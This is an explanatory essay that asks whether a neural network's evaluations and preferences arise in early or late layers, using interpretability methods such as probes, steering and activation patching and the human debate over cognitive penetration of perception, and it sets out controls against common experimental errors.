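# Are a neural network's values confined to late decision stages or spread through perception?

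## What does it mean for a network's values to sit early or late?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through a fixed sequence of steps, called layers. Training, not a programmer, sets the rules the layers follow, by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs improve. Networks that learn from human text acquire internal states that track matters people care about, such as cruelty, fairness and pain, and many also choose consistently between tasks when given a choice. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can look for these states one layer at a time.

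People have long asked whether a creature sees first and judges afterwards, or whether its wants already shape what it sees. The question is more concrete for a neural network, because its layers run in a fixed order and researchers can inspect and alter each one. The early layers may establish what the input contains and leave the late ones to evaluate it, or evaluation may already begin close to the input.

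### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from language models with the transformer design, which underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A transformer receives its text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The standard description of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back:

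stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block (a small network within the layer) then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Layers add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Finding information at layer 40 therefore does not show that it arose there. "Early" and "late" always refer to layers, not to positions in the text. In the sentence "The nurse withheld the painkiller from the patient," no layer at the token "nurse", however late, can hold anything about this painkiller, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

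Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Gemma-3-27B has 62 and GPT-3 has 96. Layer 20 is almost two thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but about a fifth of the way through GPT-3. Comparing models therefore requires relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. "Early" means roughly the first third and "late" roughly the last third.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train, without changing the network, to read a property from the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 recovered the number of characters on the current line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Training the same probe at every layer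 shows where a property is easiest to read, but it does not show that the network uses the property. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in their survey of methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer to change a model's output. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built one for valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is. They ran a model on 224 short passages about positive states such as contentment and relief, and 224 about negative states such as dread and weariness. They averaged the middle-layer activations for each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most, so that the vector would not reflect ordinary differences between texts. Adding the vector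 makes the model's writing more positive and subtracting it makes the writing more negative, in proportion to the amount added or subtracted.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a set of directions, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activations have dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so that only a few directions are active on any one input. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it (as "food", for example) based on the texts that activate it. The reconstruction is never perfect, and what it leaves out may affect the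 network's output.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift helps locate the components that carry information about it. Copying intact activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it.

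A circuit is a set of internal features or components and the connections through which they produce an output. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". A real circuit, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, controls line breaks. It combines features for the current position in the line with features for the line's width to get the number of characters remaining, then compares that number with the length of the next word to determine whether a line break follows. A circuit for a moral judgment would be especially informative about depth because it would trace the steps from the words to the judgment, but it would hold only for the behaviour and contrasting inputs that the researchers chose.

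### Three things that go by the name of "values"

Value-relevant content is information about matters people evaluate. For the sentence about the nurse, it includes that the patient was probably in pain, that the drug would have helped, and that the nurse held it back. A network could carry all of this as it carries the colour of the nurse's uniform, without any state that marks the event as good or bad. Some directions with moral names may carry only this kind of information. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for "Care" at every layer of 14 models by averaging the activations for scenarios about care and subtracting the average for scenarios about fairness, loyalty, other moral concerns or social convention. Such a direction separates one moral subject from another, but further tests are needed to establish whether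 it also separates kindness from cruelty.

An evaluation is a representation of how good or bad something is by some standard. By ordinary moral standards, the nurse did wrong. If the previous sentence had mentioned that the patient was dangerously allergic to the drug, the nurse would have done right, and the evaluation should flip while most of the content stays the same. The standard doesn't have to be the network's own. A model that predicts text has to account for both the anger of the patient's family and the satisfaction of a villain who bribed the nurse, and it can represent both evaluations without basing its own choices on either.

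An evaluation that drives the network's own choices is a preference. A network with only the evaluation would rate the nurse's act as cruel if asked, but would help plan it as readily as it would help prevent it. Berg and Kaiser found a similar gap in practice. They attached the valence vector to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The hidden valence hardly affected the choice in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Lack of practice in answering questions cannot fully explain this, because the effect was still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. The effect emerged mainly in the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

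Usage in the literature varies. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "evaluative" representation, such as representing an ice cream as good, from "descriptive" representation, such as representing it as cold. "Good" here means good to the model in its current context. The paper sets three tests for a direction. It must predict what the model chooses, its response must change when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and steering along it must change the choice. A direction that passes all three represents a preference in the sense used here, but one that represents the villain's satisfaction would normally fail.

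### What "perception" can mean for a language model

A language model has no sense organs and receives only a sequence of integers that stand for tokens, so "perception" can refer only to the processing that determines the meaning of that input. This processing is still considerable. Gurnee and colleagues describe the line-breaking model as perceiving a visual property of text that it never sees, and they found "visual illusions", which are character sequences that disrupt its count.

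Recognising words is more basic still. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", and ran Llama 2-7B on each. When they replaced the output of one early attention block in the "error" run with its output from the "poor" run, the model's late activations came to resemble those for "poor". Across about 6,400 such pairs, this single replacement closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two words. Twelve models assembled fragments into words in the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers.

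The meaning of a sentence depends on more than its individual words, however. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to statements about feeling or not feeling an emotion. At the emotion word, the early layers responded similarly to both versions, and the response to the negated version fell to near zero only by the late layers. If perception includes understanding "not", it continues well past the first third of the network. Evaluation in the middle layers might then happen alongside perception rather than after it, so we cannot distinguish perception from judgment by depth alone.

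### Two pictures, and a mixture

On the first picture, a network represents facts before it makes value judgments. This picture owes some of its appeal to the stages that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, after deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones in several small models. Most of these changes did little harm, but removing the first layer ruined the predictions. From this and other measurements, they inferred that a model first joins fragments into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then from about halfway converts features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the choice among them. They call the scheme tentative and its boundaries fuzzy. It also supports the first picture less than it seems to, because it places features before predictions rather than facts before values, and Lad and colleagues count sentiment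 among the features of the second stage.

On the second picture, evaluation happens throughout the network. In a modest version, the early layers represent good and bad alongside the facts. In a bolder version, this early evaluation also influences how the network determines the facts. That would be the nearest analogue of cognitive penetration, the philosophical term for the direct influence of beliefs or desires on perceptual processing.

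| Evidence | Facts first, judgment last | Evaluation throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Early probes recover who did what to whom. Probes for good and bad beat the lexical floor only in later layers. | Probes for good and bad beat the lexical floor within the first third. |
| Intervention | An early change alters the verdict only by altering the facts. | An early change can alter the verdict while answers about the facts stay the same. |
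| Training | Training on human preferences does its work in late layers, and the base model's early layers would serve just as well. | Such training also reshapes early layers, and restoring the old ones would undo part of its effect. |

The lexical floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the words alone. A word such as "cruel" reveals the verdict, so an early probe is evidence of evaluation only if its accuracy exceeds the floor. The entry on intervention needs similar care, because late layers work on what early layers wrote. Erasing "withheld" at layer 2 will change the verdict whether values sit early or late. To distinguish the two, an intervention must change the verdict while leaving the network's representation of the facts unchanged.

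A network might also represent content in early layers, evaluate it in middle layers and form preferences that influence its choices in later layers. Some results from *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces decisions involving pain and pleasure in a language model, suggest this order. Probes ranked descriptions of pain by intensity best at layers 1 to 3, probably using surface cues, while agreement with the model's decision was generally higher in later layers. However, the strongest single correlation between the pain–pleasure direction and the decision came from the attention output at layer 2, so the order is not strict.

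The answer may also differ between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E4B encodes valence in early layers, while Apertus-8B builds it up gradually through the late layers. The same label can also refer to different representations at different depths. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is succeeding. Its versions before and after layer 13 are nearly at right angles, so probes that succeed on both sides of that layer need not be detecting the same representation.

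### Where to read values and where to change them

Anyone who wants to monitor or alter a model's values has to pick a layer, and the best layer for reading them can differ from the best layer for changing them. Berg and Kaiser steered at the middle layer of every model they tested, while Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two thirds of the way through. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe generalised best at layer 32 (a relative depth of 0.52). Steering worked best at layer 23 (0.37), where it moved the chance that the model chose the steered task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Steering probably worked best at the earlier layer because a change needs enough remaining layers to act on it.

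If judgment comes last, a developer could read a model's values near the output and correct them there. If evaluation runs throughout, the same correction would not fix any slant in how earlier layers represent the facts. The mixed case would complicate monitoring. An alarm triggered by moral content would go off at a nursing textbook, and one triggered by evaluations would go off at a novel with a cruel nurse in it. A developer who wants to know what the model itself will do with the painkiller needs to measure its preferences.

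## When does a belief or desire count as changing perception?

The bolder version of the second picture, on which a network's evaluations influence how it determines the facts, resembles an old claim about people. In 1947 the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that people's values and needs shape what they see. He and a colleague had found that children overestimated the size of coins compared with cardboard discs. About 300 similar experiments followed over the next decade, in a movement known as the New Look. Philosophers of science such as Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn cited these experiments in arguing that observation cannot settle a scientific dispute if the observers' theories already influence what they see.

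Critics of the New Look agreed that beliefs affect what people report, but asked which of these effects happen in perception itself. Most of the criteria below come from that debate.

### Encapsulation and early vision

The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many scenes, so vision needs further information to settle on one. The New Look psychologists concluded that perception is a kind of thinking, open to everything the perceiver knows. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, replied that an inference can draw its premises from a small, fixed stock. He compared perception to a reflex. A person who knows that a friend would never poke her in the eye still blinks when the friend's finger comes close, because the blink reflex has no access to that knowledge. Fodor pictured a perceptual module as a special-purpose computer with "a proprietary database". It can use its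 current input and the contents of that database, but not the person's other beliefs or desires. He called this restriction informational encapsulation.

Fodor's shortest argument that perception is partly insulated from beliefs and desires is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and wanting the illusion to stop doesn't change how they look. This shows that some beliefs and desires don't affect some perceptual processes. Others may still do so, and Fodor did not claim that the illusion rules this out.

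Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argued that early vision, the stage that works out the three-dimensional shape and layout of surfaces, cannot use any of the perceiver's beliefs, expectations or goals. Cognition can act before this stage, by directing attention, and after it, when the perceiver identifies what is there. For example, recognising a woman as Ms Jones may require knowing her habits and whereabouts.

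Early vision can still be sophisticated on this account. When dots on a screen move as if they were attached to a rigid object, people see a solid shape turning in depth, even though they know the screen is flat. Pylyshyn explains that evolution wired the visual system to fit a regularity of the world, that points moving together usually belong to rigid things. The system doesn't need to represent that regularity as a belief. The weights of a network's early layers could embody assumptions about people in much the same way.

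Pylyshyn accepted that cognition can affect vision as a whole, so the significance of his claim depends on how much of vision the protected stage, early vision, covers. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception.

Encapsulation is also a poor test for a layered network, because layers pass it too easily. Quilty-Dunn points out in *Attention and Encapsulation* that if each layer of a system receives information only from its neighbours, every layer is technically encapsulated. An early transformer layer likewise has only its own weights and the stream that reaches it, so its design makes it encapsulated whether or not it evaluates anything.

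### The grey banana: perception or judgment?

An effect counts as penetration only if it changes how things look, not just what the perceiver concludes about them. A 2006 experiment by Hansen and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the two. They gave people realistic images of fruit in their usual colours and asked them to adjust each image until it was grey. People adjusted the banana past grey, to slightly blue. The natural explanation is that a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them, so they added blue to cancel it.

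A sceptic can reply that the banana looked grey and people only judged it to be yellowish. But in *Cognitive penetrability of perception* (2013), the philosopher Dustin Stokes considers a similar study, in which people adjusted a grey patch until it matched the lightness of a face. He observes that to explain that result the same way, the sceptic has to suppose that people looked at two visibly different shades and reported a match anyway, with both still in front of them.

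A better objection to the banana result is that the effect may come from visual memory, not from the belief that bananas are yellow. The effect was weaker with outline drawings. Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*, says this is because drawings look less like the real bananas on which the belief was based. But someone who recognises the drawing still believes that bananas are yellow. If the size of the effect depends on how lifelike the picture is, a stored link between a certain look and a certain colour explains it at least as well, and Fodor could place that link inside the visual system's own database.

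Psychologists partly address the problem of judgment by measuring sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from noise, separately from the person's readiness to say "yes". *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses* (Vetter, Badde and colleagues, 2024) reviews many studies of this kind. In one, which controlled for attention, people looked at black-and-white images that seemed to be meaningless patches. After seeing the full photograph, they became better at detecting edges in the patchy version.

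A change in sensitivity, meaning how well people can tell stimuli apart, rules out a mere change in what they were willing to report, but it doesn't establish that a belief caused the change. Pylyshyn cites older experiments with fragmented pictures in which telling people what kind of object to expect did not speed up recognition, while a separate study found that showing them a more complete version of the picture helped. Measuring sensitivity can also miss a real change in perception. For example, if every texture felt slightly rougher, people would be no better at telling them apart.

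### Blurred vision and squinting

Under Pylyshyn's first criterion, from 1980, any process influenced by beliefs or goals counted as cognitively penetrable. Critics pointed out that believing there is a monster under the bed raises the heart rate, which would make the heart cognitively penetrable. Pylyshyn later required that the change in the process "bears some logical relation to what the person knows".

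Finley gives the example of a woman whose vision blurs because she believes that she will do badly in a presentation. The belief causes anxiety and adrenaline, which strain her eyes. Any other belief that frightened her as much would have had the same effect. Some philosophers require an intelligible connection between the belief and the experience. Finley thinks this is too loose because the blur would qualify, since everyone understands why nervous people see badly. She prefers the philosopher Wayne Wu's condition that perception must draw on the belief as a source of information.

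Stokes doubts that any such condition belongs in the definition. He thinks that Pylyshyn's version assumes a disputed computational theory of mind, and that people who reject the theory can still ask whether thought changes perception. His own definition requires that the experience depend causally on a cognitive state and that the causal link between them be internal and mental. This definition includes some odd cases. Suppose that fear of an exam brings on a migraine, and the pain makes everything look reddish. Stokes acknowledges that this case meets his definition because each step is mental, even though the colour has nothing to do with exams.

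It makes sense to keep a condition on content for a network, because almost any disturbance of an early layer changes something in later layers, and without the condition every such disturbance would count as penetration.

A driver who wants to read a distant road sign squints, and the sign becomes sharper. The result fits the content of her desire very well, but the desire worked by changing the light that reached her retina. *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation* (Clarke, 2020) treats a deliberate head movement the same way. An influence is direct only if every step occurs inside the organism and can be described in psychological terms. The case of the woman with blurred vision also fails this test, because part of the route runs through her eyes, so the migraine case is a cleaner test of whether content matters.

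The strictest test of whether a belief or desire affects perception directly is to hold the object, the lighting, the sense organs and the direction of attention fixed. Finley finds this too strict. If someone sees a banana in a room with yellow lighting, the lighting may explain part of the colour they see and a belief the rest. She requires only that outside causes not explain the whole effect.

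Researchers can meet the strict standard more easily with a network, because they can run the same tokens twice and alter only an internal state. Adding "The nurse is cruel" to the prompt is a less controlled test, because the sentence may induce a negative evaluation but is also evidence about what the nurse probably did.

### The dispute over attention

Someone looking for a red shirt in a drawer attends to red, and the red things stand out. Her goal affects what she sees even when her eyes don't move. Whether this counts as cognitive penetration is probably the hardest disagreement in the field to resolve.

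Pylyshyn placed attention before early vision, where it selects what gets processed. This account works best for attention to a location, which resembles moving one's eyes. Attention to a colour or an object is harder to treat as a change of input, because the visual system seems to need to process red to some extent before it can favour red things. Vetter and colleagues therefore don't count shifts of spatial attention as a cognitive influence, but they usually count attention to features and objects as one. Wu, Jesse Prinz, Christopher Mole and the psychologist Gary Lupyan go further and regard attention as a common way for cognition to change perception.

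At the opposite extreme, Quilty-Dunn argues that no effect of attention breaks encapsulation. A system is encapsulated if its store of information excludes what is stored elsewhere. The wish to find the shirt may strengthen the signals for red, but the visual system doesn't access the wish or use it as a premise, so its store of information stays the same.

This is convincing as a claim about encapsulation, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry. A person whose fears direct her attention to every frown in a room will end up with a slanted view of the people there, even if her visual system never used those fears as input. Quilty-Dunn argues that debates about encapsulation should be separate from debates about whether perception is neutral evidence.

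Clarke separates them differently, by imagining perception as a series of modules, each passing its output to the next. He suggests that cognition could alter the output between two modules. His example is an experiment with a five-by-five grid. People saw 12 dots, then another 12, and had to find the one empty position. They did well if the second set came within 50 milliseconds, when vision merges the two, and badly at 100 milliseconds. When they had at least a second and a half to imagine the first dots still in place, they did almost as well as if all 24 had appeared together. If the mental image really combined with what they saw, thought influenced perception by supplying a new input, without adding to any module's database.

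A steering vector also acts between processing stages, changing the next layer's input but not its weights. A successful steering experiment is therefore compatible with encapsulation in Clarke's sense, but it may still show that an evaluation can change how later layers encode the facts.

(The attention blocks of a transformer are a different thing: every input goes through them, whatever the network's goals.)

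### Expert perception and the effects of learning

Trained observers notice things that beginners miss. Pylyshyn thinks that most of them have learned where to look and how to classify what they find. His best example is the sexing of day-old chicks, which takes years of practice. Biederman and Shiffrar found in 1987 that the experts had learned which small features to compare and where to find them. Novices who were told where to look quickly became experts too. Other kinds of practice do seem to change early vision. Practice improves texture discrimination, for instance, but often only for the trained eye and at one place on the retina, which suggests local tuning rather than the influence of a belief.

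An influence on perception can be synchronic, operating while the person processes the present scene, or diachronic, building up over time through learning. Paul Churchland argued against Fodor that diachronic influences matter too. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are badly disoriented at first, but after about a week they can act normally. If their perception has changed, and not just their ability to cope, then experience can reshape how people see. Churchland added that scientists hold their theories for years, so the worry that theories colour observation is about slow effects. Fodor answered that in cases like the lenses, the sensory system recalibrates itself without help from beliefs.

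Even the Müller-Lyer illusion may have a history of this kind. In *Diachronic Penetrability*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) dispute Fodor's case for neutral observation using long-standing findings about the illusion that they say philosophers have neglected. Some theorists trace the illusion to growing up among rectangular rooms and buildings. If they are right, childhood learning could produce an illusion that persists whatever the adult knows.

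Pylyshyn similarly thought that a judgment repeated often enough could become automatic, lose its access to general knowledge and become part of the visual system. He even left open whether early vision encodes simple evaluative properties such as "dangerous". He ruled out only those properties that the system would need general knowledge to identify.

That matters for neural networks because training is a diachronic influence, and in ordinary use a language model's weights no longer change. A probe that finds good and bad in the first few layers might have found only the result of training. That finding would support the modest version of the second picture, on which early layers represent value alongside the facts, but it would not show that an evaluation changes how the network represents the facts while it processes a sentence. Pylyshyn could accept the finding without giving up his thesis.

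### Jill, Jack and circular evidence

Stokes eventually recommends defining cognitive penetration by its consequences. Philosophers and psychologists care about it because it would threaten the neutrality of scientific observation, the power of perception to justify beliefs, and the modular picture of the mind. A good definition should therefore pick out something that has at least some of these consequences and that nobody can explain away as an effect on memory, judgment or attention.

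An example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel shows the threat to justification most clearly. Jill believes that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his face look angry to her, and she then takes his face as further evidence that he is angry. Her reasoning is circular, although it seems to her that she has simply looked at him and seen anger. Stokes thinks it would be worse if desires changed perception in this way, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.

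A network's reasoning could be circular in the same way. Suppose a story says only that the patient never got the painkiller, and the network already evaluates the nurse negatively. If that evaluation led the network to encode the omission as deliberate, and the apparent deliberateness then supported a harsh verdict, the negative evaluation would be partly supporting itself. A researcher who compared probes of the network's factual representations with its moral judgment would find that they agreed, so the comparison would not reveal the circularity.

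Judgment can produce a similar circle without any change in perception. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching a sunrise together. Even if it looks the same to both, Brahe reports that the sun is rising and Kepler that the horizon is dropping. So finding a circle would show that something has gone wrong, but not whether it went wrong in perception or in judgment.

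### Is there a border to cross?

All of these criteria assume that perception ends somewhere. For Fodor, the border is architectural and depends on what information each system can use. The philosopher E. J. Green also defends an architectural border, but one that lets beliefs affect perception in restricted ways. In Green's view, perceptual processes can compute only over a limited range of dimensions, while thought has no such limit. Applying this view to a network would mean examining which properties its early layers can represent.

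Newen and Vetter argue for a more gradual transition, with many intermediate stages in which perception and cognition mix. Vetter and colleagues cite two findings in support. Activity in the first visual areas of the cortex differs depending on whether people have to classify the same picture of an animal as a dog or as a mammal, and pupils shrink more at a picture containing the sun than at an equally bright picture containing the moon. They conclude that cognition can influence many of the senses, but not all, and that not every piece of knowledge can affect every percept. They concede that the dispute depends on what counts as cognitive. Someone who classes object recognition as perception will see much of this evidence as perception influencing itself.

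Lupyan doubts that there is a border between perception and cognition. He draws on predictive coding. In this theory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, higher levels of a hierarchy send predictions down and lower levels send errors back up. If expectations take part in processing at every level, it is unclear what would count as a purely perceptual stage.

A layer's depth in a network is exact, but nothing marks which layers count as perception. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a particular fact, such as whether the nurse acted on purpose, and asking whether an evaluation changes how the network represents it. That question makes sense on all of these views.

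### Criteria for a network

An experiment would show that an evaluation penetrates a network's processing of the facts if it met these conditions:

1. The evaluation changes the network's representation of a specified fact, and not only its verdict or its willingness to give a certain answer.
2. The input tokens stay the same, and the effect does not depend on the network reading its own earlier output.
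3. The change fits the content of the evaluation. Reversing the evaluation should reverse the change, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not produce it.
4. The effect occurs within a single run with fixed weights. Researchers should report differences due to training separately, as diachronic effects.
5. If the evaluation works by altering which tokens the network draws on, researchers should say so, since whether that counts is disputed.
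6. Later layers use the altered fact. Otherwise the change has no bearing on what the network concludes or does.

The evaluation must also arise before the representation it is supposed to change. This is a severe restriction in a transformer, because each run goes through the layers in one direction.

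## Which errors in the human studies can recur in studies of networks?

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 160 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, moods or desires change what people see. They argued that none of them is convincing and blamed six recurring errors. For each error, they described experiments in which a simple check made a well-known effect disappear, or appear where it should have been absent.

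Their conclusion about people is still disputed, but the six errors are mistakes in reasoning from evidence, and a researcher who looks for moral evaluation in layer 5 of a language model can make all of them.

### Looking only for confirmation

An astigmatism that made El Greco see the world stretched would not explain why he painted unnaturally long figures, though people once thought it did. He would have seen his canvas stretched too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out and his figures would have had normal proportions.

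Firestone and Scholl turned this fallacy into a test. Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2012 that thinking about unethical actions makes the world look darker. Their participants reflected on ethical or unethical actions, then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If unethical thoughts darken everything, they darken the patches too, and the effect should vanish. But people still picked a darker patch after reflecting on an unethical action, so the original result can't have come from a change in how the room looked.

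The test works only if the distortion affects the measuring device as much as the thing measured. In a second experiment, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a doorway-like gap to be narrower. The effect persisted when they answered by matching the gap to another gap, even though the other gap should have looked narrower too. Critics objected that the distortion would not affect the other gap because nobody meant to walk through it, but the participants had imagined walking through both.

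The general remedy is to work out in advance where an effect should be absent and test for it there. A researcher who expects early layers to evaluate will try many layers and probes, and some will succeed. Transformers allow an unusually exact null prediction. If two stories are identical up to the word where one of them turns cruel, the model's activations before that word are identical too, and no probe can distinguish the stories from those activations. If a probe nevertheless predicts the verdicts in a large dataset from the opening words alone, the openings must correlate with the verdicts, perhaps because more of the cruel stories start in prisons.

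Steering experiments can include a check that works like El Greco's canvas. Suppose that adding a "bad" vector at every token makes a model rate a nurse's failure to give a painkiller as more deliberate, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researcher could add a second nurse with an equally ambiguous omission to the prompt and ask which of the two was more deliberate. The vector now acts on both descriptions, so the comparison should stay roughly the same. If the model starts to favour one nurse, the vector is probably affecting the choice of answer. This prediction is only approximate because the model processes the second description in light of the first, so the researcher should also swap their order.

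### Judgment, and what a probe can compute for itself

In 2004, Witt and colleagues found that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The extra effort might have changed how far away the target looked, or only how far away people concluded it was. In 2009, Woods and colleagues tested these possibilities by asking some participants how far away the target "visually appears" and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. Throwing the heavy ball raised the estimates only in the second group.

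Political values can produce the same confusion. Caruso and colleagues reported in 2009 that conservatives rated darkened photographs of Barack Obama as more "representative" of him than lightened ones, while liberals did the opposite. The researchers interpreted this as an effect on perceived skin tone. Firestone and Scholl suspect that conservatives would also prefer a picture of Obama with red horns to one with a halo, but that preference would not mean they see him with horns.

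Researchers would make the same error with a network if they asked a model whether the nurse acted on purpose and treated the answer as a measure of how the model represents the facts. A separate probe for the nurse's intent, applied to layers before those that determine the answer, is a better measure.

Probes create a further problem that has no close human parallel. A probe is itself a small trained system, so it may produce the moral evaluation itself instead of reading it from the network. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Researchers measure this with control tasks, in which they keep the network and the sentences, replace the true labels with arbitrary ones and train the same probe again. Shuffling the labels across sentences gives a chance baseline. A harder version ties the arbitrary labels to words, so that every sentence about a nurse is labelled "good"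 and every sentence about a surgeon "bad". A probe can then succeed on new sentences by learning each word's label. If it scored 90 per cent on real moral labels and 88 per cent on these, the 90 per cent would be poor evidence of moral evaluation in the network.

Another control is to train the probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so anything the probe can decode from it comes from the input and the architecture.

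Even a probe that passes these controls can mislead. For example, a layer might hold two numbers about an act, the good it does the patient (*a*) and the trouble it causes everyone else (*b*). If later layers compute the act's value as 3*a* − *b*, an act with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has a value of 5.

A linear probe on this layer learns the weights 3 and −1 and recovers the value perfectly, because the probe itself combines the two numbers, which the network has not yet done. Deleting the probe's direction seems to confirm that the network has already computed the value, because the output becomes zero for every act. For example, removing the component of (2, 1) that lies along (3, −1) leaves (0.5, 1.5), and the output becomes 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. A network that had already computed 3*a* − *b* and stored it as a unit would give the same probe and deletion results.

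Control tasks don't help here, because a probe with two weights has almost no capacity to memorise. Checking what else the deletion changed is more useful. In this example *a* fell from 2 to 0.5 and *b* rose from 1 to 1.5, so the verdict disappeared because the facts changed. If the network kept the value in a separate unit alongside *a* and *b*, switching off that unit would remove the verdict and leave *a* and *b* unchanged. The check requires the researcher to know which facts feed into the value. It also fails if the layer has only two dimensions, because storing *a* and *b* is then equivalent, after a change of coordinates, to storing the value and one other combination of *a* and *b*.

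A perfect linear probe in an early layer is therefore compatible with the picture on which judgment comes last.

### Demand and response bias

Bhalla and Proffitt reported in 1999 that people wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper. But people who are given a backpack without explanation and then asked to estimate a slope can easily guess what the experimenter expects, and in later work more than three quarters of participants did. When Durgin and colleagues told people in 2009 that the backpack held monitoring equipment, the effect disappeared. When they asked participants what the experiment was about, only those who had guessed the hypothesis showed the effect.

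The cover story brought the slope estimates back to what people gave with no backpack. Some defenders of the original findings object that a cover story introduces new demands of its own. This defense requires that people saw a steeper hill and lowered their answers by exactly enough to cancel the effect.

Balcetis and Dunning's (2010) study of desire had a related flaw. They taped a gift card to the ground and offered it to whoever threw a beanbag closest. People threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, as if the valuable card looked nearer. But they may have thrown short to improve their chances of winning, for instance by allowing for a bounce. People threw farther when Durgin and colleagues asked them to hit the card directly.

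Language models trained on human approval often give the answer that a prompt seems to suggest, so a loaded question about the nurse can produce a harsh reply regardless of what the earlier layers represent. The question can also create the evaluation that the researcher hopes to find, because a probe applied after "Was this morally wrong?" may detect the model computing its answer. It is safer to read the activations on the story itself and put the question after it, since later tokens cannot affect the activations on earlier ones. An instruction placed before the story can still affect them.

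Steering can produce a cruder response bias. A vector that seems to make the nurse's omission look deliberate may only make the word "yes" more likely. To check for this, researchers can ask whether the omission was accidental, which should make the expected answer "no", and whether the nurse wore a uniform, which the vector should not affect. They could also copy Durgin's debriefing and ask the model what the experiment was about, but the same bias could affect its reply.

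### Low-level differences

Levin and Banaji (2006) showed people a Black face and a White face with the same average luminance. The Black face looks darker, and readers can see this on the page, which is rare in this literature. Many philosophers and psychologists took the effect as strong evidence that racial categories change perceived lightness.

Two pictures with the same average luminance and contrast can still differ in other ways. The Black face seems more brightly lit and has a darker jawline, while the White face has darker eyes. Firestone and Scholl blurred both pictures to hide the faces' race while preserving average luminance and contrast. Most people then said the two faces had the same race, but still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. Patterns of light and shade alone can therefore make one face look darker. Race might still add to the effect in the original pictures,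 but the demonstration gives no evidence that it does.

Baker and Levin replied in 2016 that blurring the faces had not removed race. When they made people choose between "African-American" and "Caucasian", about 75 per cent labelled the blurred faces correctly. Firestone answers in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* that his argument concerns only the people who did not categorise the faces by race, however few they are. A forced choice is also weak evidence that people had noticed race. When 100 people had to assign the same two labels to a black square and a white square, all of them called the black square "African-American" and the white square "Caucasian".

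A probe with two labels must assign one of them to every input, and it will use whatever separates the examples. In text this is usually vocabulary, so a moral probe must beat the lexical floor. Researchers can also copy the blurring experiment by shuffling the word order, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the information about who did what to whom. If the probe does equally well on the shuffled text, vocabulary can account for its success.

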